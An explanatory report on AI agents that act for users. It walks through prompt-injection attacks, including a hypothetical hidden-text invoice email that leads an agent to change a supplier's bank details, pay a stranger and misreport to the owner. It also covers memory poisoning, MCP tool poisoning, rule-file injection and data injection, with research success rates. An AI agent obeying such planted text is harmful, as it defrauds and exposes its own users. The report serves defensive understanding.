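# AI agents that act for users: why developers prioritise them and what security risks they bring

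## What agentic features let a model do

An AI agent is a system in which a model, usually a large language model (a program trained to predict and produce text), uses tools on a user's behalf to pursue a goal over several steps. The tools may search a mailbox, open a web page, run a program or make a payment. OpenAI and Anthropic began to offer such systems in 2024 and 2025, and by late 2026 they had built them into their main products, ChatGPT and Claude. An agentic feature is any product function that lets the model act, such as by sending messages, buying goods, editing files or running code. These features create a security problem that a plain chat program mostly avoids, because an agent reads material from strangers while it has access to its user's accounts.

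The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, describes an agent in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. This covers anything from one model with a few tools to many models working together. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in guidance written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, distinguishes agents from generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video for a person to use. An agentic system connects the same kind of model to other software so that it can plan and act without a person stepping in each time. For example, a chatbot asked to help move a dentist's appointment drafts a message for the person to send. An agent with access to the person's mail and calendar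 can find a free afternoon, write to the dentist and change the calendar entry.

A single conversation can now move from chat to agentic work. In October 2026 Anthropic merged Claude's chat with Cowork, its agent for office work, for enterprise customers. *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that every conversation starts as a chat, and when a task needs code or files, Claude continues it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. A person doesn't have to start each task. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* (The Next Web) reports that ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, can act once, on a schedule or when an event occurs. The Australian agency and its partners call such starting conditions triggers. If the trigger is an incoming email, the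 sender decides when the agent runs.

### The loop

The model can only take in text and images, known as its context, and produce more text. The harness, which is the software around the model, does everything else. It supplies the context, runs the model's tool calls and enforces limits.

A run begins when the harness assembles the context from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools (each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes) and the user's goal. The model then produces either an ordinary message or a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness can carry out. A tool call to a mailbox might consist of the tool's name, "search mail", with the words to look for and the earliest date as inputs. The harness checks the request against its rules, sends it to the mail service and adds the result to the end of the context. Then it runs the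 model again on the longer context. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

Two features of this arrangement matter for security. First, the model can reach the mail service or the bank only through the harness, which can refuse a call, record it, or hold it until the user confirms the action in an approval prompt. The Frontier Model Forum calls the harness "a natural control point" for this reason. Second, the user's instruction and the text of a stranger's email end up in the same context, as text of the same kind. This makes possible prompt injection, text that makes a model do something its user did not ask for, which the next section explains.

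Many agents also have a memory. The harness stores notes from one task and adds them to the context of later ones, so users don't have to repeat their preferences. The Forum points out that a false statement stored in memory can keep influencing what the agent does long after its source is gone.

### An example: paying this week's invoices

Suppose a small joinery firm has an assistant connected to its inbox, accounting software and bank. On Friday the owner types a single instruction, to pay this week's invoices. Three have come in: £1,840 from a timber merchant, £410 from a van-hire company and £265 from an accountant. An ordinary run might go as follows.

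| Tool call | Times | Access it uses | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox for invoices received since Monday | 1 | Read mail | Three messages with attachments |
| Open each attachment | 3 | Read mail | Amount, due date and bank details |
| Look up each supplier | 3 | Read accounts | Saved bank details and the matching order |
| Enter each bill | 3 | Change accounts | Confirmation |
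| Check the balance | 1 | Read bank account | Enough to cover £2,515 |
| Pay each bill | 3 | Make bank payments | A payment reference |
| Mark each bill as paid | 3 | Change accounts | Confirmation |
| Tell each supplier that payment is on its way | 3 | Send mail | Confirmation |

That one sentence leads to twenty tool calls. In a cautious set-up, the harness would show the owner each supplier, amount and account number and wait for approval before making the payments. In a less cautious one, it would request approval once for all three payments, or not at all. The model then writes the owner a short report and the loop stops.

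The model produced each call in this list after the previous result had entered its context, rather than following a plan written in advance. If the van-hire company had no record in the accounts, the run would have gone differently. The Australian guidance lists pursuing "underspecified objectives" as a characteristic of agentic systems, and the owner's instruction is an example. "This week's invoices" could mean those that arrived this week or those due this week. In the run in the table, the agent used the arrival date, so a bill that arrived ten days ago and is due today would go unpaid, even though no one had attacked the firm.

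Longer runs are also more likely to go wrong. If each of the twenty calls had an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole run would be right about 82% of the time (0.99^20). At 99.9% per call, the figure is about 98%. The independence assumption is crude, and the true figure could be higher, because an agent can often recover from an error message by trying again, or lower, because a misreading at the start spoils every later call. Still, the calculation helps explain why a model that seems nearly faultless in conversation can be unreliable at bookkeeping.

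### How an agent gets its access

Most of those calls need a credential, which is a password, token or key that lets its holder act with someone's access. Much of what can go wrong later depends on where the credential comes from.

An agent that operates a browser where the user is signed in to a website can do nearly everything the user could do there. This is because the site places a small identifying file, a cookie, in the browser at sign-in and then accepts requests that carry it. Dots, OpenAI's name for assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between chats, gained this ability on 2 December 2026. They sign in through ChatGPT's own password manager or through 1Password (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the dot asks to sign in, the user checks the address and approves a saved login, and the dot stays signed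 in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. OpenAI says that with 1Password the model never sees the password. That keeps the password from leaking, but the dot can still use the account while the session is open.

Other designs give the agent less access to the user's logins. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, users of an earlier product took control of the agent's browser to type a password, and ChatGPT did not capture what they entered. Anthropic gave Cowork a separate browser and says in *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* that the user's own tabs and logins stay out of it.

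A delegated token lets an app use someone's account without handling their password. Most people have seen the screen that asks them to allow this, which usually relies on a standard called OAuth. The user signs in with the service itself, which then issues the app a token, a string of characters that stands for a stated set of permissions and usually expires. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an extension of OAuth under which a token can name both the program making a request and the person it is acting for. A service that supports this extension can tell whether a request comes from an agent or its owner.

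On 27 October 2026 OpenAI let ChatGPT connect to Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar. Engadget's *ChatGPT can work with your iCloud Mail and Calendar* (2026) reports that users connect them by creating app-specific passwords. According to Finance.ua's *ChatGPT теперь можно подключить к iCloud Mail и Calendar*, the mail connection lets ChatGPT find and read messages, work on drafts and send mail. The calendar connection lets it view, create and edit events, and both connections let it read contacts but not change them. Permission for one does not extend to the other, and the user can revoke each app password separately. These controls limit what ChatGPT can do, but permission to send mail still lets it write to anyone. A narrower credential is possible in principle, and it is central to the case for limiting agents by design.

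At work, an agent usually has the same access as the employee using it, so a finance director's agent can see what the director can see. TechRadar's *Claude can now join your weekly meeting to take notes* reports that Claude's connectors to programs such as Salesforce and Workday follow the user's existing permissions and act with the user's approval.

**Keys in a developer's environment.** Programmers keep credentials on their machines so that their tools can reach other services without asking each time. Ganesan lists the usual ones as a key for logging in to servers, an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub, a profile for a cloud provider, and a token for publishing packages. A coding agent that runs on the same machine inherits them all. They are bearer secrets, so whoever holds one can use it from any computer for anything it permits. The agent can therefore publish software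 under the developer's name, even though no one decided that it should.

**MCP connections.** The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. A company runs an MCP server, a program that publishes a list of tools with descriptions, and the harness copies those descriptions into the context so that the model can call the tools like any others. The payments company Stripe offers an MCP server. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet*, a business owner's agent can use it to send invoices and payment links, change products and prices, analyse revenue and issue refunds.

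The server still needs a credential for the service behind it. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. He also cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them still valid. Both sets of figures are second-hand, and servers published by hobbyists may be less secure than those run by banks and payment firms. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the standard allows permission to be limited to one task, or even to a single use, but that the protection depends on whether the developer building the connection applies those limits.

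If the joinery firm's owner connected mail and accounts with delegated tokens and the bank through an MCP server, the agent has standing permission to read every message, change any entry and pay anyone. This Friday's task requires only three payments to three suppliers whose details the firm already holds.

### The main kinds of product

The first public versions could do less than current ones. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a model that operated a computer by looking at its screen, and a month later it published MCP. OpenAI released Operator, which clicked through websites in a remote browser, in January 2025. On 17 July 2025 it combined Operator with its research tool in ChatGPT agent (ForkLog, 2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* quotes OpenAI's description of a single task that moves from a browser to a downloaded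 file, then to a command line and back to the browser. OpenAI now marks its own launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), as outdated.

**Assistants with connected accounts** are the products most like the joinery firm's. OpenAI introduced dots for Pro subscribers in September 2026 and extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December. A dot has its own computer in the cloud, works around the clock and can link to more than 4,000 apps, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a television that drops $300 in price a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot detects the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Plus users in the United States can also buy things through ChatGPT's Wallet feature, again with their approval.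 OpenAI has been adjusting how often dots ask for approval. PYMNTS quotes the company as saying that a dot is now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given" while still checking before important actions.

Anthropic's counterpart, Claude Duet, is for professionals and small-business owners, and opened to a waiting list of American subscribers on 21 October 2026. In *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), Anthropic says that Duet sends a brief each morning on what matters across the user's apps, watches those apps through the day and takes on tasks such as scheduling and sales forecasts. Anthropic also says that Duet never directly sees passwords or sign-in tokens, and that a classifier, an automated check separate from the agent, approves its actions. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*, Duet can check accounting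 software for unpaid invoices and prepare payroll for review. It asks before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything, and it may not trade securities or move money between accounts even when the user agrees. For purchases it uses a virtual card, which hides the user's real payment details. Duet could do most of the joinery firm's Friday task, but it would probably not be allowed to make a bank transfer to the timber merchant, so the owner would have to do that herself.

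**Browser and computer-use agents** work through the same screen a person would use, so they need no special connection to a service. They run in the same loop as other agents. The harness takes a screenshot, the model returns a click or some typing as its tool call, and the harness performs it and takes another screenshot. The agent can read anything on the page and change anything the signed-in user could change there, which is a lot on a bank's site. Developers now tend to build this ability into their assistants. Dots and Duet each have their own browser, and OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it would retire Atlas, its separate browser (Engadget, *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*). The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which the agent can browse but has none of the user's credentials. This mode is useful for comparing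 prices but not for paying a bill.

**Coding agents** such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit a project's files, run its tests and operate the services around it. Ganesan notes that they now also send changes to a shared code repository, publish packages and set up cloud resources. They can start other programs too, and the agent's own safeguards do not monitor what those programs do. Coding agents perhaps have the widest reach of the products here, since an agent that can run any command on a machine can reach most of what is on it. The cloud versions run elsewhere, away from any access keys left on the developer's machine. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes agents for whole teams, built on the cloud version of Codex, that write and run code, use connected apps and remember what they have learned, so people who have never written a program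 can use the same technology.

**Groups of agents** divide a task among several models. One agent may plan the work and assign parts of it to others, sometimes starting new agents to do so, and they may work in parallel. The workspace agents just described come with templates for finance, sales and marketing, so a company could easily have several at work, each reading what another wrote. Together, the agents can read and change whatever any one of them can. The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical case close to the joinery firm's, in which a company lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers, and over time its other agents start accepting that agent's output without checking it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a person can hardly review every output when agents act at the same time and share context.

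### How capable agents are

The best-known measure is the "time horizon" from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

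METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. An estimate needs tasks long enough that the model fails about half of them, and if the set has few of these, the result is only a lower bound. Agents have become much more capable, but the latest gains are hard to measure. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra and Duet on Claude Opus 5.5, both later models than the one METR measured in May.

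The figure is also easy to misread. It measures how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR draws its tasks mainly from software work, where a test can show whether the result is right. Most importantly, the figure is the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success, and a firm that pays suppliers needs far better reliability than that. An agent may well be able to do two days of an engineer's work in an afternoon and still occasionally enter a bill twice.

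Developers admit this about their own products. Anthropic warned at Duet's launch that the agent can misjudge urgency and misread context. It may also miss updates that arrive between its checks, which come every few hours, and it is less developed for personal errands such as booking tickets, according to Mint's *Meet Claude Duet*. Paying the timber merchant is a sensitive task, and the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell these systems, lists as an open problem the need for standard tests of how reliably agents handle such tasks when nobody is attacking them.

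## How outside text can take over an agent

Prompt injection is possible because a model receives the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request and any tool results as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that sequence reliably distinguishes commands from material to read. An instruction in a supplier's email can therefore shape the next tool call just as the user's instruction does.

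A direct prompt injection comes from the person typing to the model, while an indirect one comes from content the agent reads. Indirect injection matters more for agents because the attacker needs no access to the product and only has to leave text where the agent will look, such as in an email, a product review, a shared document or a calendar invitation. Security researchers use the term "untrusted content" for anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written.

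The harness labels each part of the model's input as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give tool results less authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these labels internally to identify who is speaking. They built simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which speaker the model takes a passage to come from. They trained the classifiers on identical passages under different labels, so that only the labels could make a difference. They then gave a small open model a short conversation about gardening that included text in the style of the model's own reasoning. The classifiers estimated an 85% probability that the model took this text to be its own reasoning, and the estimate was still 85% when the researchers relabelled the text as a user's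 message.

The model seems to judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifiers measured the least confusion in the model about who was speaking, and 70% of the time when they measured the most. Running the classifiers requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers cannot run the same test on the models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

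### Why a database can keep commands and data apart

Older software had a similar fault, which programmers have largely fixed. Many early websites built commands in SQL, the language databases use, by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could make the database run it. This is called SQL injection. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends a fixed command with a blank in it and supplies the value for the blank separately. If the joinery firm's accounting software looks up suppliers this way, the database treats whatever fills the blank as a name. If someone enters a command to delete every record, the database searches for a supplier with that name instead of running the command.

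In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison with SQL injection gives developers false comfort. A model has no equivalent of the blank that keeps data separate from commands in a database query, because "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter uses a system that scores CVs. The developer intends the scoring rule as an instruction and the CV as data, but a candidate who hides a sentence telling the system to approve the application may get an interview. Developers can train a model to favour the real instructions, mark the CV as data or scan it for suspicious phrases. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks, and he doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the risk.

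### The invoice run with one hostile email

Suppose a stranger knows which timber merchant the joinery firm buys from. On Thursday the stranger sends the firm an email that looks like a follow-up to the merchant's invoice. The visible part is a short note about a change of bank. Further down, in white text on a white background, the stranger gives a new account number, claims that the owner has already agreed to the change, and asks for the supplier's record to be updated before the next payment.

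On Friday the owner gives the same instruction, to pay this week's invoices. The search now returns four messages instead of three, and the agent opens them all. Its context now holds the owner's instruction, three genuine invoices and the stranger's entire email. The hidden part of that email looks the same as the rest because the mail tool returns the text without its colours.

Next the agent looks up each supplier. For the timber merchant, the accounts hold one bank account number and the email gives another. The email says the merchant has changed banks and the owner has approved the change, which is plausible because suppliers do change banks. If the model accepts this explanation, it infers that updating the record is part of paying the invoice. It then edits the merchant's bank details in the accounts and, a few steps later, pays £1,840 to the stranger. This run has two more tool calls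 than the ordinary one, one to open the fourth email and one to edit the record. The payment call differs only in the account number.

Every system involved works as its makers intended. The harness passes on both calls because the agent is allowed to edit accounts and make payments. The bank receives a valid credential over the firm's own connection, with a request for a sum the firm can afford. A bank that compares the payee's name with the account holder's might raise a warning, but it has no way to tell that the account number came from a stranger. The agent then tells the timber merchant that payment is on its way, so the merchant has no reason to chase it for some days. It also reports to the owner that it has paid three suppliers a total of £2,515. An approval prompt showing the account number would let her stop the payment if she noticed that the number had changed.

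Barracuda, which sells email security, has described a similar attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, an invoice email contained hidden text aimed at AI tools that summarise mail. The text was meant to make the tool list a fake urgent task, changing a supplier's payment details, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. That attack still needed a person to make the payment, whereas the joinery firm's agent can make payments on its own.

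### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, meaning that it misuses authority from one party to do what another party wants. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also had its own permission to write in a system directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file for the notes, the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, regardless of the customer's own rights.

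Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. The joinery firm's agent is in the same position, because it uses the owner's authority over the bank account to pay an account number supplied by the stranger. The bank can check that the agent has permission to pay, but not who wanted this payment made.

Hardy's solution was to tie permission to the request. A customer who wanted notes in a certain file would have to give the compiler permission for that file, which they could do only if they had that permission themselves. David C accepts that designers can protect ordinary programs from this kind of confusion but calls language models "inherently confusable", because a model cannot reliably tell which party a request comes from. He advises designers to assume that an attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools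 would allow, which for the joinery firm would include emptying the bank account.

### What an attacker needs

The danger comes from combining hostile input, such as an email, with a large permission. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses an established method, source-and-sink analysis, to find these combinations. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party or following a link. The analyst looks for paths from a source to a sink and checks what blocks them. In the joinery firm, the inbox is a source, and the powers to edit records, make payments and send mail are sinks. In the hostile run, the model's judgement was the only safeguard between them.

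In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives users a simpler test for one harm, exfiltration (sending private data to someone who should not have it). He warns against any agent that combines private data, untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. In OpenAI's terms, the untrusted content is the source and the outside communication is the sink.

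An agent with access to a mailbox can read an attacker's text, find private data and send it out. In an example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a user asks an agent to reply to the overnight emails. One email tricks the agent into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. OpenAI adds that such a broad request makes the attack easier. If the user had asked for a reply to one named customer, the agent would have had less reason to open the hostile email or look for bank statements.

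Removing any one of the three elements blocks the theft. If the joinery firm's agent had no access to private data, it could still read and answer the stranger's email, but it would have nothing worth stealing. If it read only the firm's own records, it could still send mail, but the stranger would have no way to influence it. If it could communicate only with the owner, it could still read the accounts and the hostile email, and the stranger might get it to write a false report, but the data would stay inside the firm.

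The third option is harder than it sounds. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by making any web request, even one that only loads an image, or by showing the user a link to click. A bank transfer could leak data too, since the recipient can read the payment reference.

Other harms need no outside channel for data at all.

| Harm | What the agent must be able to do | Needs a way to send data out? |
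|---|---|---|
| Stealing the firm's supplier list | Read the accounts | Yes |
| Paying a stranger | Make payments | No |
| Deleting mail or records | Delete them | No |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Edit the accounts | No |
| Running a hostile program on a developer's computer | Run commands | No |
| Misleading the owner | Write a report | No |

An attacker still needs a source for every harm in the table. But a firm that stops its agent from sending any data out is protected only against the first harm. The run with the hostile invoice would still go ahead, except that the agent couldn't send the courtesy notes to suppliers.

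### Memory, tools and other agents

The hostile email reached the agent through a search that the owner's request made necessary. Other routes are harder for a user to see.

Outside text can also plant false notes in an agent's memory, which *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls only a document, web page or email that the assistant processes, not the memory itself. The attack works only if the assistant stores the false memory, retrieves it in a later conversation and then acts on it. To test the first step, the researchers built 700 cases in which false memories were hidden in ordinary documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted far better, storing only 15 of the 200 aimed at an agent's actions.

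Once a later session had retrieved a false memory, agents did what the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. The researchers measured the steps separately and ran the later sessions in a simulated environment, so neither figure gives the success rate of a complete attack. *MemoryDojo* (2026) models a similar attack in which the hostile text arrives in a tool result. The memory system makes its notes from the record of the whole session, so it can save the text without any further action by the attacker. At the joinery firm, the agent could still pay the wrong account a month after the owner deleted the stranger's email, because of a stored note that the merchant had changed banks.

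Outside text can also reach an agent through its tools. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) identifies three places where the operator of an MCP server can put text in front of the model: the tool's description, which the model uses to plan; the description of the tool's inputs, which it uses to fill in a call; and the result the tool returns. The software that connects agents to these servers copies all three into the context word for word without checking them. A hostile description can therefore take effect even if the agent never calls the tool. If the joinery firm added a free currency converter, the converter's author could use the description to ask for a copy of the latest invoice with every request.

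*MCPGuard* (2025) attributes the success of such attacks to models treating descriptions as trusted guidance. It also describes tool shadowing, in which a hostile server offers a tool with the same name as a genuine one and the agent's software calls the wrong version. A server can also steal data without misleading the model, because its code handles everything the agent sends it. Checking a tool at installation can miss malicious code added later. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that the publisher of the MCP package postmark-mcp released fifteen harmless versions before adding a line that sent data out.

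Coding agents face a related risk from rule files, which contain standing instructions on how to write code and which developers often download from strangers. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in such files, and two popular coding assistants ran unauthorised commands in 41% to 84% of tests. The tests used models from 2025 and let the assistants run commands without asking, as many programmers do.

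In a group of agents, one agent's output becomes another's input. Suppose the joinery firm gives the inbox to one agent and the bank to another, hoping to keep strangers away from the money. The first agent reads the hostile email and passes on a note that the timber merchant has a new account. The second agent sees only the note, which comes from a part of the system it normally relies on, so it pays the new account. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) attributes this spread to message passing, shared trust and the lack of any check at the boundary between agents. It credits Lee and Tiwari with first showing, in 2024, that a hostile prompt can copy itself from agent to agent. *When Child Inherits* (2026) examines how a single injection spreads when agents start other agents. Dividing the work protects the firm only if the second agent or its harness checks the note against something the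 email could not have changed, such as the merchant's original contract.

### From orders to false facts

Early research on prompt injection mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that a third party could also inject prompts by leaving text for a model to retrieve. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Bing's sidebar in the Edge browser could follow instructions on the page a user was viewing, even ones the user could not see. They also predicted that attackers would target email assistants, store injections in a model's memory and write prompts that spread from one mailbox to the next. Few products then had the access to make these attacks practical.

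The first attacks were direct instructions to AI agents. OpenAI says an attacker could add them to a Wikipedia article, and models would often follow them. As models got better at ignoring such commands, attackers turned to social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people.

OpenAI illustrates the change with an email that outside security researchers reported to it in 2025. The message reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It lists ordinary tasks such as finalising job descriptions, along with a request to find an employee's name and address in another email and submit them to a supposed compliance system. The writer also claims that the reader's assistant is already fully authorised to do this. In OpenAI's testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might bear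 on the process for new employees. That request favoured the attacker because it matched the email's subject and encouraged the model to follow up whatever it found. OpenAI does not give the number of trials, and it says that most attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses.

A filter that looks for commands to ignore earlier instructions would find nothing in this email. The email is harmful only because its claims are false, and OpenAI compares spotting such text to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The user knows whether the company has such a compliance system, but a filter can't determine this from one message.

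In agent data injection, the attacker gets the model to accept false data as true without giving it any instructions, whereas even a persuasive email contains a request. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a tool result mixes data of different reliability. In an email record, for example, the mail service fills in the sender's address, which the agent can normally trust, but the sender controls the body.

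Suppose the joinery firm's owner has told her agent to accept new bank details only from the merchant's known address. The stranger formats part of an email's body to look like a separate email from that address. An ordinary program uses exact punctuation to tell where one field ends and the next begins, so the imitation would not fool it. A model interprets the layout approximately, so a rough resemblance can be enough to make the agent pay the stranger while following the owner's rule.

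An ordinary instruction injection makes the model treat the attacker's text as instructions, while a data injection makes it treat that text as trusted data. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text. In both cases the harness places A inside the untrusted data, so the model receives (I, T, U + A). The model then behaves as if it had received (I + A, T, U) after an instruction injection, or (I, T + A, U) after a data injection.

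Choi and colleagues tried data injection on six models. It succeeded in 31% to 43% of attempts when the data was in JSON, a common structured format, and in 33% to 100% when it came from web pages. They then tested agents with strong defences against prompt injection. Ordinary instruction injections succeeded less than 1% of the time, while data injections succeeded up to 50% of the time. The defences try to stop outside text from changing the agent's task, but a data injection doesn't change the task.

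## Why developers put agents first

Developers know that outside text can take over an agent, and OpenAI has published attacks on its own products. Even so, both OpenAI and Anthropic have made agents central to what they sell. Their statements and finances suggest four reasons: customers pay for finished work, long tasks use more of what the companies sell, competitors are building the same products, and agents speed up the companies' own research.

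Much of the evidence comes from the share prospectus that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, before it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. A prospectus is better evidence than a launch post because the law penalises false statements in it, but its purpose is still to sell shares. Anthropic warns that no outside party has verified several of its operating measures, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). OpenAI is still a private company, so its figures come from its executives and from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

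### Customers pay for finished work

OpenAI presents agents as a way to do work that used to cost too much. In *The work now within reach*, it argues that a business could fix a process that once took too much specialist time, or enter a market it could not have served profitably. On the page for DevDay, its developer conference, OpenAI promises new models, tools and agents that will help programmers build faster and take on more ambitious projects.

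Anthropic uses the term "Virtual Collaborators" for systems that "work alongside humans to perform complex, multi-step work". Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, quotes Anthropic's prospectus on two of them, Claude Code and Cowork. Anthropic released a preview of Cowork in January 2026 and says it spread faster than Claude Code had at the same stage.

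In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects agents to do much more. The powerful AI he describes is more than a "smart thing you talk to" because it can use every interface available to a remote worker. It can therefore order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions.

Coding came first, probably because companies already spent heavily on programmers and developers can quickly test whether code works. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Anthropic's early focus on training its models to code brought it a steady stream of business customers.

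Estimates of coding agents' revenue come mainly from investor research, which is weaker evidence than the prospectus. They are usually run rates, meaning revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* puts Claude Code's run rate at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts Anthropic's total run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025. If both are right, Claude Code brought in between 11% and 28% of Anthropic's revenue at the turn of the year.

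That range leaves out programmers who use Claude through another company's coding tool, so coding as a whole must account for more. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* attributes much of Anthropic's revenue to customers who pay to use its models for coding, but gives no percentage.

OpenAI started with consumers and has moved towards businesses. In *The next phase of enterprise AI*, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote that business customers provided more than 40% of revenue and would match consumers by the end of 2026. She also reported 3 million weekly users of Codex. In November 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that businesses now provided most of its revenue, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026). Neither statement shows how much of that revenue comes from agents.

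### Long tasks use more of what developers sell

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, so it earns more when its models process more text. Anthropic calls this the "pay-for-intelligence" model and expects it to keep providing "the substantial majority" of its revenue for the foreseeable future, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

An agent processes far more text than a chatbot because the model reads its whole, growing context again before each tool call. Suppose a task starts with *c* tokens of context, each step adds *r* tokens and the model runs *n* times. It then reads this many tokens in total:

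*nc* + *r* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The joinery firm's invoice run had twenty tool calls and a closing report, so *n* is 21 if the agent makes its calls one at a time. Suppose, for illustration, that the model starts with 5,000 tokens and each later step adds 1,000. Over the whole run it reads 315,000 tokens, 63 times what it reads to give one chat answer from the same starting point. With forty calls, the total is 1,025,000 tokens, more than three times as many. Developers usually charge less for text that the model has just processed, so the bill rises more slowly than the token count, but still much faster than the number of requests the user types.

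OpenAI says its pricing lets customers "spend more as they find more value". Usage pricing seems to give developers a reason to favour long tasks. This is an inference, but the spending figures fit it. Rijo reports that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person who uses Claude's business plan for work other than coding. Anthropic has an interest in turning these people into Cowork users.

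Customers who adopt Claude tend to spend more each year. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900% in September 2026. This means that a group of customers who spent $100 in one year spent roughly $900 in the next, including those who left or cut back. Some of this growth must come from customers who had only just started trying the product a year earlier.

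Large businesses provide much of the revenue. Financial Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from more than 950 a year earlier. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue, or some $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026.

Developers sometimes make each task cheaper. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Customers must then run about 67% more tasks for revenue to stay level (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67), so the cut makes commercial sense only if cheaper agents attract much more work. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its price cuts on cheaper models had increased usage.

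Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* said that some organisations had already pulled back because of usage costs. It expected Anthropic to work on making Claude Code cheaper before making it more capable.

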